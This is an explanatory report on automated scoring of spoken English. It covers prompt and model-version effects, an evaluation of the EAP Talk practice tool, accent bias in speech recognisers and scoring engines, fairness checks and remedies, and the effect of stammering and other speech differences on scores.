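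### Changes of prompt and model version

The prompt a provider gives a language model can affect scores a good deal. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 prompts with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each marking 153 undergraduate essays. Gemini's accuracy depended mostly on how detailed the marking criteria were, while GPT's depended mostly on the instructions for arriving at a mark. Both those instructions and information about the usual spread of marks affected Claude's accuracy.

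When language models marked essays at one university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error of 5.8 marks out of 100, and the worst had an error of 10.9. Giving every essay the average mark would have been more accurate than the worst combination, with an error of 7.0. The difference between the best and worst combinations exaggerates the effect of prompt wording, because the best used Gemini and the worst used Claude, and the researchers picked out both extremes after seeing the results. The models also marked essays, not speech. Still, a provider can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

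Running the same prompt several times doesn't reveal this problem. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains why with simulated data. In the simulation, real differences between answers have a variance of 1.089. Differences that depend on the particular prompt and model add 0.278, and random variation between runs adds 0.108. If a researcher repeats one prompt with one model, the second part stays the same each time and looks like a real difference between answers:

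$$\text{agreement between runs}=\frac{1.089+0.278}{1.089+0.278+0.108}\approx .93$$

If the question is whether another suitable prompt and model would rank the answers the same way, that part counts as error:

$$\text{reliability across prompts and models}=\frac{1.089}{1.089+0.278+0.108}\approx .74$$

In this simulation, averaging five runs of one set-up raises the second figure only to .78. Averaging four runs, one for each combination of two prompts and two models, raises it to .88. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any provider that cites repeatability as proof of reliability.

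A new model version can also score more harshly or leniently than the old one. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), researchers had several versions of Gemini score the same 209 recordings of conversations with automated voice agents. For audio clarity, human raters and Gemini 2.5 Flash both averaged between 4 and 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 2.81.

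These recordings were not language tests, but a similar change in a speaking test could push many applicants below a university's minimum score. Before switching versions, a provider should score the same examiner-marked recordings with both and compare the average scores at each level and for each first language. A provider using an open model such as Qwen can avoid the problem by keeping the same version for as long as it likes.

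## EAP Talk: a practice tool in university English classes

EAP Talk is a free website and app on which students practise speaking English for academic purposes (EAP). Bin Zou, an applied linguist at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (XJTLU) in Suzhou, China, developed it with colleagues from the university's English Language Centre. It had more than 3,000 users during a trial, according to XJTLU's *On call 24/7* (2021), in which Zou describes it as a "standby teacher" for practice outside class. Students use its scores to decide what to practise next, not to apply to university, as they do with PTE Academic scores.

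### Tasks, scores and feedback

*Review of EAP Talk* (Wang and Zou, 2023) describes the main tasks. For reading aloud, students choose a text, which may be a single easy sentence or several difficult paragraphs. They listen to a native speaker's recording and then make their own. The software scores it out of 100 for fluency, pronunciation and "integrity", which presumably means reading the whole text. It also colours each part of the text by how well the student read it, from yellow for the best to purple for a fail.

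The presentation task is closer to an interview question than to a seminar presentation, because an on-screen avatar asks a question and the student records an answer. The software scores the answer on the IELTS criteria (fluency and coherence, grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary) and converts the result to TOEFL and PTE scores. It also marks mispronounced words and grammar mistakes in red in a transcript of the answer.

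Wang and Zou want the tool to give more written advice. In their example, it would tell a student who keeps saying "I like" to try "I'm into", which would be poor advice for an academic presentation.

Pack (2023), an outside reviewer, makes more basic complaints in *A Review of the AI Feedback Generating Website "EAP Talk"*. Pack reports getting a score of 2.63 with no indication of the maximum, and no transcript. Pack, a native speaker with an American accent, consistently scored high for fluency and low for pronunciation. Speaking more slowly and carefully raised the pronunciation score but lowered the fluency score. This is one person's experience of an early version, but it shows how a student trying to raise a score could end up practising unnatural speech.

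### How comparative judgement works

*Evaluating an AI speaking assessment tool* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2025) compared EAP Talk's scores with human judgement. The researchers randomly selected 20 recordings of a 22-word sentence read aloud and 20 presentations lasting 15 to 102 seconds from a pool of 64 first-year students. Zou developed EAP Talk, so he has an interest in the results, although the article declares no conflict of interest. The tool's entry in Apple's app store lists him as the provider and XJTLU and the Suzhou government as the project's funders. XJTLU also funded the study.

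The main human measure was *comparative judgement*, in which judges listen to two recordings and choose the better speaker. People tend to find this easier than marking a single performance. It also removes the problem of harsh and lenient markers, because a judge can't be harsh on both recordings in a pair.

A statistical model then turns these choices into a scale. It gives each recording a value for quality, $a$ for recording A and $b$ for recording B, so that

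$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}$$

Suppose judges prefer recording A to recording B in three comparisons out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so the best estimate of the gap between $a$ and $b$ is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If they also prefer B to recording C three times out of four, the model puts A about 2.2 above C. It therefore predicts that judges would prefer A to C nine times out of ten, even though nobody has compared the two.

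Liu and colleagues used an *adaptive* version, in which software roughly estimates each recording's quality from the first choices and then pairs recordings of similar quality. A comparison provides more information when its result is harder to predict. If $p$ is the chance that the first recording wins, the statistical information in a comparison is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.09 when one recording should win nine times out of ten.

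Five EAP teachers each judged 38 pairs per task. The total of 190 equals the number of possible pairs among 20 recordings (20 × 19 ÷ 2), so the adaptive method saved the judges little work. The resulting scales had reliabilities of .95 for reading and .91 for presentations, so the judges' choices were very consistent. But all five judges were native speakers of Mandarin, and they had taught at university for an average of only 2.6 years. They may have easily understood pronunciations that a seminar group abroad would find confusing.

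As a second check, two more experienced teachers marked all the recordings using TOEFL criteria.

### Agreement on read and spontaneous speech

| Scores compared | Reading aloud | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| EAP Talk and comparative judgement | .75 | .40 |
| EAP Talk and first teacher's marks | .59 | .53 |
| EAP Talk and second teacher's marks | .74 | .31 |
| The two teachers' marks | .77 | .49 |

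Liu and colleagues conclude that the tool needs only minor adjustments for reading aloud but significant improvement for spontaneous speech. Twenty recordings per task are too few to establish either conclusion securely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of .75 runs from about .46 to .90, and for the .40 from about −.05 to .72. If the tool were equally accurate on both tasks, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The article labels all these correlations significant at the 1% level, but with 20 recordings that requires a correlation of about .56. The .40 and the .31 aren't significant even at the usual 5% level.

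Still, there is good reason to expect lower agreement on presentations. When a student reads aloud, the software already has the text and only has to compare the recording with it. In free speech, it first has to transcribe what the student said, which leaves more room for recognition errors. *The human–machine correlation in automated speech evaluation*, Wang and Min's analysis of 67 studies, found a smaller difference in the same direction. For overall speaking proficiency, the average correlation was .745 on tasks with fixed wording and .668 on free speech.

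Human markers also agree less about presentations than about reading. Correcting for this with the ceiling formula raises the tool's average correlation with a teacher's marks from .67 to about .76 for reading and from .42 to .60 for presentations. Inconsistent marking explains about a third of the gap between the tasks. It can't explain the gap in the comparative judgement results, since those judges were nearly as consistent about presentations as about reading.

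A more likely explanation is what the judges listened for. Four of them thought aloud while making some of their choices. For reading, 91% of their comments concerned delivery, such as pronunciation, rhythm and pauses. For presentations, 49% concerned delivery and 37% concerned how well the student developed and connected ideas. EAP Talk has a score for fluency and coherence, but none for how well a student develops an idea.

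Other coaching software has the same gap. *A Survey of Automated Presentation Coaching* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 systems, and only three assessed content. Those three checked whether speakers covered the key points on their slides, not how well they argued. The pronunciation tools in the survey worked on single words or short sentences read aloud, not on long talks.

### Students' views and peer feedback

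The 64 students used EAP Talk for 20 to 30 minutes in each weekly class for nine weeks. Because the tool gave little detailed feedback, Liu and colleagues added feedback from classmates. At the start of each class, students spent ten minutes practising with the criteria for their final speaking exam. They then listened to each other's recordings in pairs and commented aloud, and a teacher settled disagreements about the criteria.

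The researchers interviewed four of the students. Three liked using the tool in class, and one said it helped him spot mistakes. But a student they call Angela found its feedback vague and said, "I don't trust the scores it gives me." All four preferred human feedback. One said that classmates usually commented on content, while the tool covered pronunciation and grammar. Two warned that a classmate with weak English may not be much help.

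All four students also said they had become more confident, one of them only tentatively. They had spent those weeks in an English course at a university with international teachers, so the tool may not be the reason. The claim that peer feedback "markedly improves speaking skills" has even less support. The four students said in interviews that they found the feedback useful, but Liu and colleagues did not compare students' speaking before and after receiving it, or with the speaking of a group that received none.

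A larger study, *Exploring EFL learners’ perceived promise and limitations*, collected questionnaires and interviews from 366 users of EAP Talk at five universities. The users reported better pronunciation, grammar and presentation skills, but they doubted the speech recognition and the scores, and wanted fuller explanations and corrections.

### What evidence a practice tool needs

Williamson and colleagues proposed their agreement thresholds for high-stakes tests. An unfair score does less harm in a practice tool, because the student can record the sentence again or ask a teacher, and nobody loses a university place. But students act on the words marked in red more than on their rank among classmates. Correlations between total scores can't show how often those words are really wrong, which is more important to know for practice.

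Suppose a student says 100 words and mispronounces 10. The tool flags eight of the ten, plus four words that the student said correctly. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Suppose a better student mispronounces only two words in 100. If the tool's error rates stay the same, it will flag on average 1.6 mispronounced words and 4.4 correct ones. Nearly three quarters of its flags will then be wrong, so a tool that helps beginners may mislead advanced students.

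*Mispronunciation Detection Without L2 Pronunciation Dataset in Low-Resource Setting* (2025) describes software for learners of Finland Swedish that favors precision over recall. It gives learners a few corrections that are probably right and misses other errors. This is sensible for practice, because a false correction may lead students to change a pronunciation that listeners already understood, which is worse than leaving an error uncorrected.

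Pronunciation feedback can help even when some of it is wrong. Silpachai, Neiriz and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective feedback accuracy and pronunciation improvement*, gave 30 Chinese speakers feedback on their English pronunciation and deliberately falsified some of it. On the items they practised, learners improved by similar amounts whether 100% or 66% of the feedback was accurate, but they improved less when only 33% was. A study this small could easily miss a modest difference between 100% and 66% accuracy. A student practising alone is also unlikely to notice a wrong correction that the software repeats every time.

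How high or low the scores are overall also matters, because students may use them to judge whether they are ready for a real test. Chen and Sun (2025), in *Evaluating automated evaluation systems for spoken English proficiency*, tested three Chinese practice apps on 30 undergraduates, who answered everyday questions and gave a talk of one to two minutes. Three teachers gave the students an average of 86.4 out of 100.

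| App | Correlation with teachers' average marks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Speaking Master | .85 | 86.6 |
| TalkAI Language Practice | .87 | 86.2 |
| SmartSpeech AI Assessment | .87 | 92.0 |

These correlations are far above EAP Talk's .40 for presentations, so low agreement isn't inevitable with spontaneous speech, although the students and markers were different. SmartSpeech ranked students as well as the other two apps did but scored them 5.6 points too high. That is about 1.7 standard deviations of the teachers' marks, more than ten times the usual limit for high-stakes tests. A student could still use it to track progress, but would get a badly inflated idea of their level. Chen and Sun think TalkAI has the most potential for high-stakes testing, but 30 students on one course are weak evidence for that, especially as the three correlations did not differ significantly.

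A total score can also hide which parts of the feedback are reliable. *Impact of automated scoring on interpreting performance and self-regulated learning* compared a practice tool for student interpreters with two trained raters on 40 recordings. Total scores correlated at only .36, and the tool's average was 53 against the raters' 80. Agreement was high on logical coherence, at .79, but just .12 on whether the student had conveyed the speaker's information. Because agreement was so low on an interpreter's main job, students would do well to ignore the tool's score for it.

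A fixed text does not guarantee good feedback either. In *Pronunciation assessment in foreign language learning*, Choi (2026) had ChatGPT-4o, an older language model, rate 180 recordings of Korean high-school students reading aloud. The model gave higher scores than three expert raters on all eight qualities they judged. Its scores correlated with theirs at .56 for fluency but only .27 for individual sounds, which pronunciation exercises are meant to correct.

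Even accurate feedback is useful only if students improve. To show that, researchers need to compare students who use a tool with others who practise for the same time without it, and have people judge their speech outside the tool. Ayaz Yılmaz and Er (2026), in *AI-generated versus teacher feedback*, found both effective for developing presentation skills, with AI feedback reducing anxiety about public speaking more. However, replacing classmates with software may reduce social engagement. *Automated versus peer assessment* randomly assigned 52 learners on a public speaking course to assessment by software or by peers, alongside self-assessment and teacher assessment in both groups, and the peer group reported more social engagement.

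Practice scores can also become grades. EAP Talk lets teachers export a class's marks to a spreadsheet, and Wang and Zou suggest using it to conduct speaking exams and reduce teachers' workload. The recordings in the 2025 study came from a summative assessment, the kind that normally counts towards a grade. If the software's marks count, they need the same kind of evidence as other exam marks, and a correlation of .40 on presentations is far too low. Liu and colleagues advise having human raters check the tool's evaluations before students see them. That would be sensible for an exam, but in everyday practice it would take away the immediate feedback that is the tool's main advantage.

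## Accent: whether recognition and scoring treat first languages alike

Speech recognisers transcribe some accents less accurately than others. A candidate can therefore lose marks for an accent even when listeners would have understood every word.

### How an accent reaches the score

Suppose a Japanese student summarises a lecture by saying, "The lecturer blames urban sprawl for the rise in asthma." A classmate understands the sentence easily. The speech recogniser, trained on few Japanese speakers, transcribes it as "The lecture brings urban school for the rise in asthma." Three of the ten words are wrong, so the word error rate is 30%.

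| Measurement | What the student said | What the scorer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 10 words | 10 words |
| Vocabulary | "sprawl", a rare and precise word | "school", a beginner's word |
| Grammar | No errors | A missing article in "brings urban school" |
| Content | Names the cause of the rise | No cause |
| Pronunciation | Clear enough for a classmate | Low confidence in three words |

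A human marker who disliked the student's *l* and *r* sounds might lower the mark for pronunciation. Here the same three words lower four measurements, and the scoring model counts each lower measurement as a separate weakness.

An accent can lower a speaker's score even when the transcript is correct. The recogniser may choose all ten words correctly but with low confidence, and a scorer that uses that confidence to measure pronunciation, as Duolingo's does, would then give clear speech a low pronunciation score.

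The scoring model needs suitable training data too. If speakers of one language pause more often without being harder to follow, a model trained mostly on speakers of other languages will penalise their pauses. The marks it learns from may also be biased. *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which raters were more lenient towards candidates who shared their language background. It also cites research in which listeners' ratings of second-language speech often had little to do with how well they could transcribe it.

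A language model that processes the recording itself could respond to the accent directly. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that speech models gave to people with different accents. In head-to-head comparisons, the answers to Eastern European speakers won 31.6% of the time, the lowest rate for any accent, although a second ranking method found no significant differences. *VIBE* (2026) found that accent affected models' answers most when they gave advice and least when they reviewed a candidate, the task closest to marking. Neither study asked models to score anyone's English.

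### Recognition errors by accent

*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026, in press at *TESOL Quarterly*) compares how accurately Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and human experts transcribe accented English. The two assistants transcribed three sets of recordings. Two sets, with 12 and 60 speakers, covered Chinese, Indian, Spanish and South African accents. The third contained TOEFL answers by 40 speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish, which five experts also transcribed. The assistants' accuracy varied with the speakers' first language, but the experts' did not.

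The comparison with humans is valuable because it suggests that the assistants had trouble with speech that people could understand. But it covers only 40 speakers, about ten per language if the groups were equal, so a modest difference in the human listeners' results could have gone unnoticed. Siri and Google Assistant are also general assistants, whereas developers can train test engines on thousands of learners' recordings.

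Newer recognisers differ a great deal in how they handle accents. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine of them on sentences that volunteers had read aloud. These are the word error rates for five:

| Recogniser | US accent | England accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 11.5% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| Whisper-medium | 8.8% | 9.4% | 13.2% |
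| Whisper-large-v3 | 7.5% | 7.7% | 19.0% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 5.8% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.8% | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Every recogniser in the table made more errors with Indian accents than with American ones, but with the two newest designs the gap was 2 percentage points or less. The largest version of Whisper did worse with Indian accents than the smallest, mainly because it made up words. One speaker said, "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper returned "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The transcript is fluent and grammatical, so nothing in it would alert a scorer to the error. In other recordings Whisper repeated a phrase over and over. Without the added words, its error rates would be about 9% for Indian accents and 6.5% for American ones.

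The 19.0% figure is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 44%, which suggests that a few very poor transcripts produced much of it. Whisper matters here because Duolingo's pronunciation model and several of the experimental scorers in earlier sections use its transcripts.

Background noise can widen the gap between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but only from 5.8% to 7.4% for American ones. A provider that checks its recogniser only on clean recordings may therefore underestimate this gap for people who take the test in a noisy home.

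First language is only a rough guide to whose speech recognisers will get wrong. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) compared error rates with how much each speaker's first language differs from English. Errors generally rose with distance across six collections of recordings and four recognisers, but the study had no measure of each speaker's English proficiency. If speakers of distant languages also tend to be less proficient, some of the extra errors may come from speech that people would also find unclear.

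In Fair-Speech, one of the six collections, the pattern was reversed. Everyone in it lived in the United States, and four listeners who tried to tell native from non-native speakers were right only 59% of the time. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 8.2% for native speakers of English and 3.8% for native speakers of Mandarin. They attribute this to the make-up of the groups, since all nine recognisers had their highest error rates for Black Americans. A check that compares only first languages would group all native speakers of English together and miss the higher error rates for Black Americans.

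### Fair and unfair differences

A recogniser might transcribe "urban sprawl" as "urban school" in a student's spoken summary. A lower score is fair if the student's classmates also hear "urban school", because they miss the point of the summary, but not if they hear "urban sprawl" and only the recogniser got it wrong. A word error rate counts the error the same way in both cases, whereas a dictation test with human listeners can tell them apart.

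A small deduction is defensible when listeners can catch every word but have to concentrate, because a seminar group would have to make the same effort. E-ATP's *From Accent to Intelligibility*, a conference session for test publishers, presented a case study of Arabic-speaking candidates as evidence that accent is a weak proxy for communicative success.

Recognisers may respond to the strength of a speaker's accent when they should respond to how easy the speaker is to understand. In a 2026 study of second-language speech in Egyptian Arabic by Issa and colleagues, cited by Cheng and colleagues, Whisper made more errors with speakers whom listeners rated as strongly accented, but its errors were only marginally related to how easy the speakers were to understand. If English follows the same pattern, a scorer that relies on recognition confidence partly measures accent strength.

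Intelligibility also depends on who is listening. *Fairness of using different English accents*, a study of Duolingo listening tasks, found that people generally benefited when they shared the speaker's first language. A Korean listener may understand a Korean speaker whom a British lecturer doesn't. Since a university class contains both kinds of listener, a test of intelligibility needs listeners from several backgrounds.

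### Differential functioning

Comparing the average scores of two groups can't show whether a test treats them alike, because one group may simply speak better English. Checks for *differential functioning*, such as Pearson's, therefore compare people of equal ability from different groups. In this invented example, researchers match candidates on their reading, listening and writing, and then compare their speaking marks:

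| Level in the other skills | Share of group A | Share of group B | Average speaking mark, A | Average speaking mark, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 70% | 30% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| High | 30% | 70% | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| All candidates | 100% | 100% | 2.74 | 2.86 |

Group B has the higher average overall, yet at both levels its members score 0.2 lower than equally able members of group A. A common measure averages these gaps, weighting each level by its share of group B:

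$$D=\sum_j w_j(\bar u_{Bj}-\bar u_{Aj})=0.3\times(-0.2)+0.7\times(-0.2)=-0.2$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of group B at level $j$, and the two averages are the groups' speaking marks at that level. Dividing by the standard deviation of the marks, say 0.8, gives an effect of −0.25. Kwako and colleagues treat an effect as weak if its absolute value is below 0.17 and strong if it is 0.25 or more.

The meaning of a score gap depends on how candidates are matched. Group B may speak less well than it reads, perhaps because its schools teach little conversation, in which case the gap is fair. Matching candidates on human speaking marks rules out that explanation and isolates any difference the machine adds, but it hides any bias in the human marks. Duolingo describes checks of individual questions that match people on their overall score, so these checks are weak at detecting a fault that affects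 a whole section of the test.

### Studies of scored speech

Two earlier studies used answers from an English test for children in American schools. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers to one short question for children in grades 2 and 3. Google's recogniser transcribed the answers, and BERT, an early language model, scored the transcripts. The researchers used home language as their indicator of race and found no significant differential functioning by gender or home language. However, they had to leave out 642 of 10,147 answers because the recogniser returned an empty transcript. Some of those recordings were silent, but in others the child had spoken, sometimes in a whisper, so the analysis excluded the worst recognition failures.

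The larger 2023 study covered 15,000 students, ten first-language groups and three questions in each of two age bands. It matched students on reading, listening and writing. Among students in grades 9 to 12, human marks already showed moderate differential functioning by first language, with an average size of 0.196. BERT's scores raised that average by 0.025, a statistically significant but tiny increase. Nearly every other group did better than equally proficient Spanish speakers. Gender differences were weak. The gaps by first language were larger for longer answers, which is worrying for university tests because their candidates speak for longer than most of these students did.

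This study is also the best evidence that recognition errors do not always lower scores. Amazon's recogniser had an error rate of 26.3% for the older Vietnamese speakers and 9.1% for the Arabic speakers, yet BERT's scores did not differ significantly from the human marks for any group. BERT had been trained on transcripts with the same kinds of errors, paired with human marks, so it probably learned to match those marks despite the errors.

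That protection may depend on which speakers are in the training data, because BERT was trained on the same ten groups and questions it was tested on. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) criticises a study of essay scoring for this kind of overlap, because the results partly reflect how the researchers chose the training data. A provider whose training data contained no Vietnamese speakers couldn't count on the same result.

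BERT also received no audio, yet the gaps didn't shrink. Those gaps must have come from what students said, from the human marks, or from real differences between speaking and the other skills. Replacing audio with a transcript therefore doesn't guarantee fairness.

ETS has published more detailed findings about adult candidates. Kwako and colleagues cite *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) as a rare earlier study, in which automated scores diverged from human scores for several first-language groups. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) examined an engine similar to SpeechRater, using 26,710 answers from a large speaking test, with equal numbers of candidates from six language groups. The engine measured delivery and language but not content,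 and its scores correlated at .71 with human scores.

This table shows how far the engine's scores were above or below the human marks, compared with the same difference for Spanish speakers. The last column uses a sample in which all the groups had the same distribution of human marks, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| First language | Average human mark | Difference, all answers | Difference at the same human marks |
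|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Arabic | 2.74 | +0.06 | Not significant |
| Korean | 2.63 | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | Not significant | −0.31 |

For German, Korean and Chinese speakers, the direction reverses because the engine pulls scores towards the middle of the scale, as scoring models tend to. This hid the fact that the engine scored German speakers higher than Spanish speakers with the same human marks. For Japanese speakers, the two effects roughly cancelled out in the comparison of all answers.

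Loukina and colleagues also built a deliberately absurd model that ignored speech and predicted scores from a candidate's home country and the country where they took the test. Judged only by average differences between groups, this model looked fairer than a simulated scorer that agreed almost perfectly with human markers. An average gap near zero is therefore poor evidence of fairness unless researchers also compare people of equal ability.

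The last column probably overstates the engine's bias, however. Human marks contain random error, and two humans' marks correlated at only .66. Among people with the same mark, members of a weaker group are more likely to have been lucky, so even an unbiased engine would score them lower. A rough estimate of this effect for Japanese speakers, compared with Spanish speakers, whose average mark was 2.92, is

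$$(1-.66)\times(2.29-2.92)\approx-0.21$$

That is about two thirds of the −0.31 gap. The same calculation gives +0.15 for German speakers and accounts for nearly all of the Korean and Chinese gaps. For Japanese speakers, about a tenth of a mark remains, which could be an unfair effect of accent or a real weakness in delivery that the human markers forgave.

There is less public evidence on the engines in use today, because ETS's results by first language for the 2026 TOEFL are in an internal memo and Duolingo's bias figures are for an earlier version of its pronunciation model.

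### The World Englishes objection

Millions of people in India, Nigeria, Singapore and elsewhere grow up using English at school and work. Linguists call their established varieties *World Englishes*, each with its own regular patterns of stress, rhythm and vocabulary. Critics object that a test based on British or American speech marks these patterns as mistakes, although the speakers are following the norms of their own community. The debate predates today's scoring engines; a bibliography by TIRF (2025), a foundation for research on language education, lists Hamp-Lyons and Davies's 2008 article on "the Englishes of English tests".

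Current technology gives the objection some force. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports how often Whisper-small correctly identified recordings as English:

| Accent | Identified as English |
|---|---|
| Malaysian | 61.4% |
| Filipino | 74.5% |
| Singaporean | 75.2% |
| Zimbabwean | 83.1% |
| Hong Kong | 98.8% |
| United States | 98.5% |

If a test used such a model to filter out answers in the wrong language, it could wrongly reject a quarter of Singaporeans' English answers. Developers can avoid this by setting the recogniser to English, as Ginjala and colleagues did, but then they need another way to catch candidates who answer in a different language.

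Official materials also reflect a narrow choice of norms. According to Manna and colleagues, the speakers in TOEFL's listening tasks have accents from North America, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. TOEFL's speaking criteria rightly require intelligible speech rather than a native accent. But even if a candidate in Lagos meets that standard, the score still depends on an engine that measures clarity against its training data.

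Providers reply that human markers also favour familiar accents, and the research that Kwako and colleagues cite supports them. Pearson uses this argument to justify leaving pronunciation to the machine alone. Providers add that people can audit a machine. An auditor can run 10,000 recordings through an engine overnight, change one thing and run them again, whereas a human marker may behave differently when someone is checking. *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) describes free software that ETS has released for such checks.

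This is a good argument for auditing machines, but an audit protects candidates only if someone carries it out and publishes it. It also doesn't answer the objection about norms, because an audit can show that an engine applies the same standard to everyone even if that standard is a London accent. Test makers have to decide whose understanding counts. For university admission, it should be that of the mixed group of students and staff whom the applicant will meet. Judging speech by whether this group understands it protects speakers of established varieties from needless deductions, but not speakers whom the group can't understand.

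### Remedies

The most direct way to reduce recognition errors is to train the speech model on more of the candidates' accents. In *Beyond WER* (2026), Husain, Pandey and Singh, who work for the language-learning company Stimuler, adapted a small speech model separately for India, Indonesia and Latin America, using about 9,000 recordings for each.

| Recogniser | India | Indonesia | Latin America |
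|---|---|---|---|
| Stimuler's previous recogniser | 13.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| Whisper | 9.6% | 12.7% | 16.4% |
| Adapted model | 6.0% | 7.4% | 10.0% |

The adapted models also recognised 80 to 85% of names correctly, up from 53 to 55% with the previous recogniser. This matters when a candidate talks about a home town or a local writer. Better data cut error rates by more than half in every region, but the rate for Latin American speakers was still about two thirds higher than for Indian speakers, much as before.

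The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the transcripts for both training and testing, and a human checked only 750 of them. The adapted models were therefore trained to transcribe as Gemini does, and the test could count any Gemini errors they reproduced with these accents as correct.

Developers can sometimes correct a model without collecting accented speech. The researchers behind *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) found that models often mistake accented English for the speaker's first language or a related one. A model represents a recording as a list of numbers, $x$. From native speech alone, the researchers estimated the direction, $d$, that separates English from the other language, and removed that part of the list:

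$$x'=x-(x\cdot d)\,d$$

If $x$ is (3, 4) and $d$ is (1, 0), removing $d$ from $x$ leaves (0, 4). Removing the direction restored the identification of accented English without affecting native speech, while removing random directions had no effect. This solves wrongly rejected answers, but nobody has shown that it makes transcripts or scores fairer.

Changing the scoring model to treat first languages more alike can make it less accurate. Loukina and colleagues removed 43 of their engine's 77 measurements because the values differed too much between language groups at the same human mark. Among candidates with equal marks, the share of scoring error explained by first language fell from 11% to 5%, but the correlation with human marks also fell, from .71 to .67. This is a reasonable trade-off, though .67 is below the usual minimum of .70. Training a separate model for each first language was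 much worse. It removed the average differences between groups, but first language now explained 22% of the error at equal marks, double the original 11%, because candidates' scores depended on which language they had grown up with. Adapting only the recogniser by region is less drastic, but a provider would still have to check that two people who speak equally well get the same score.

A more thorough remedy is to change what the model is trained to predict. Instead of asking experts to rate pronunciation, a provider could have listeners from several countries write down what they hear, and train the model to predict the share of words they get right. Speakers would then get no credit for sounding native. Collecting these transcriptions is expensive because each recording needs several listeners who haven't heard the sentence before. Duolingo designed its model to measure intelligibility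 but trained it on expert ratings. Providers could at least use a few hundred transcriptions to check a model trained on cheaper ratings.

A provider needs subgroup checks to know what to repair. These checks work best when they compare people with the same dictation results rather than the same human marks. Synthetic speech could help to isolate the effect of accent. *Accent Vector* (2026) shifted an American English voice towards other accents while keeping it recognisably similar. Whisper's error rate was 5.5% with the British accent, 10.4% with the Hindi accent and 17.3% with the Spanish one. The Spanish version also scored lowest on an automatic measure of naturalness, so poor synthesis may explain some of its errors. An auditor would need to confirm that people understand all the versions before blaming the recogniser.

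Human review helps individual candidates soonest. A provider can send answers with low recognition confidence to a marker, as Cambridge did with Linguaskill. But this misses errors that the engine transcribed with high confidence, as the one about sea monkeys may have been. Markers also have their own preferences, so a provider should use people from different language backgrounds and ask them whether they understood the answer before they rate how it sounded. A provider could also show candidates the transcript that the engine scored, so that they can ask for a review of errors they wouldn't otherwise know about. The Japanese student, for example, would see at once that "urban school" was wrong.

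## Stammering and other speech differences

About 1% of people stammer, which most researchers call "stuttering". They repeat sounds, syllables or words, stretch sounds out, or get stuck silently before a word (a *block*). According to *Towards Automated Assessment of Stuttering and Stuttering Therapy* (2020), people who stammer know exactly what they want to say but have difficulty carrying out the movements of speech. A block and a search for an English word both produce silence, so measuring pauses does not distinguish them.

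### What a stammer does to the measurements

Suppose two candidates with equally good English say, "The study found that most students now work part time during term." The first takes 5 seconds, including a half-second pause after "students". The second makes the same pause but also blocks for 2 seconds before "study", holds the first sound of "students" for an extra second, spends 0.8 seconds repeating the "p" of "part", and blocks for 1.2 seconds before "term".

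| Measurement | Without a stammer | With a stammer |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Words per minute | 144 | 72 |
| Share of time silent | 10% | 37% |
| Pauses longer than one second | 0 | 2 |
| Average number of words between pauses | 6 | 3 |

If both candidates continued like this for 45 seconds, the invented scoring formula from the first section would give the first 3.3 out of 4 and the second 1.9, assuming a pronunciation measure of 0.8 for each. The second would also say 54 words instead of 108, which leaves less room for content and would lose more marks if longer answers score higher. Uehara's fluency scorer combines several measurements like these, so a stammer would lower the score through more than one of them.

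Providers' published criteria have the same effect. Duolingo's *Official Guide for Test Takers* (2026) lists speed, natural pauses, and reliance on filler words, repetition and "starting/stopping" under fluency. On Pearson's scale, a single block rules out the top fluency mark.

The type of task also affects how stammering influences a score. Some people who stammer avoid a word they find hard to say by choosing another. In a free answer, this may hide good vocabulary, but it lets them keep speaking. Candidates who have to repeat a sentence exactly or read a text aloud lose marks if they substitute words, and most of the raw points for TOEFL speaking now come from repetition.

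### Other speech differences

Dysarthria is weak or poorly coordinated movement of the speech muscles, for example after a stroke or with cerebral palsy. It can slow speech and blur consonants throughout an answer, so the recogniser may get many words wrong and the pronunciation score may fall. A person with a cleft palate may speak at a normal pace, but air escaping through the nose weakens sounds such as "p", "b" and "s". Fluency measurements would then look normal, but the pronunciation score would fall and the transcript would contain more errors.

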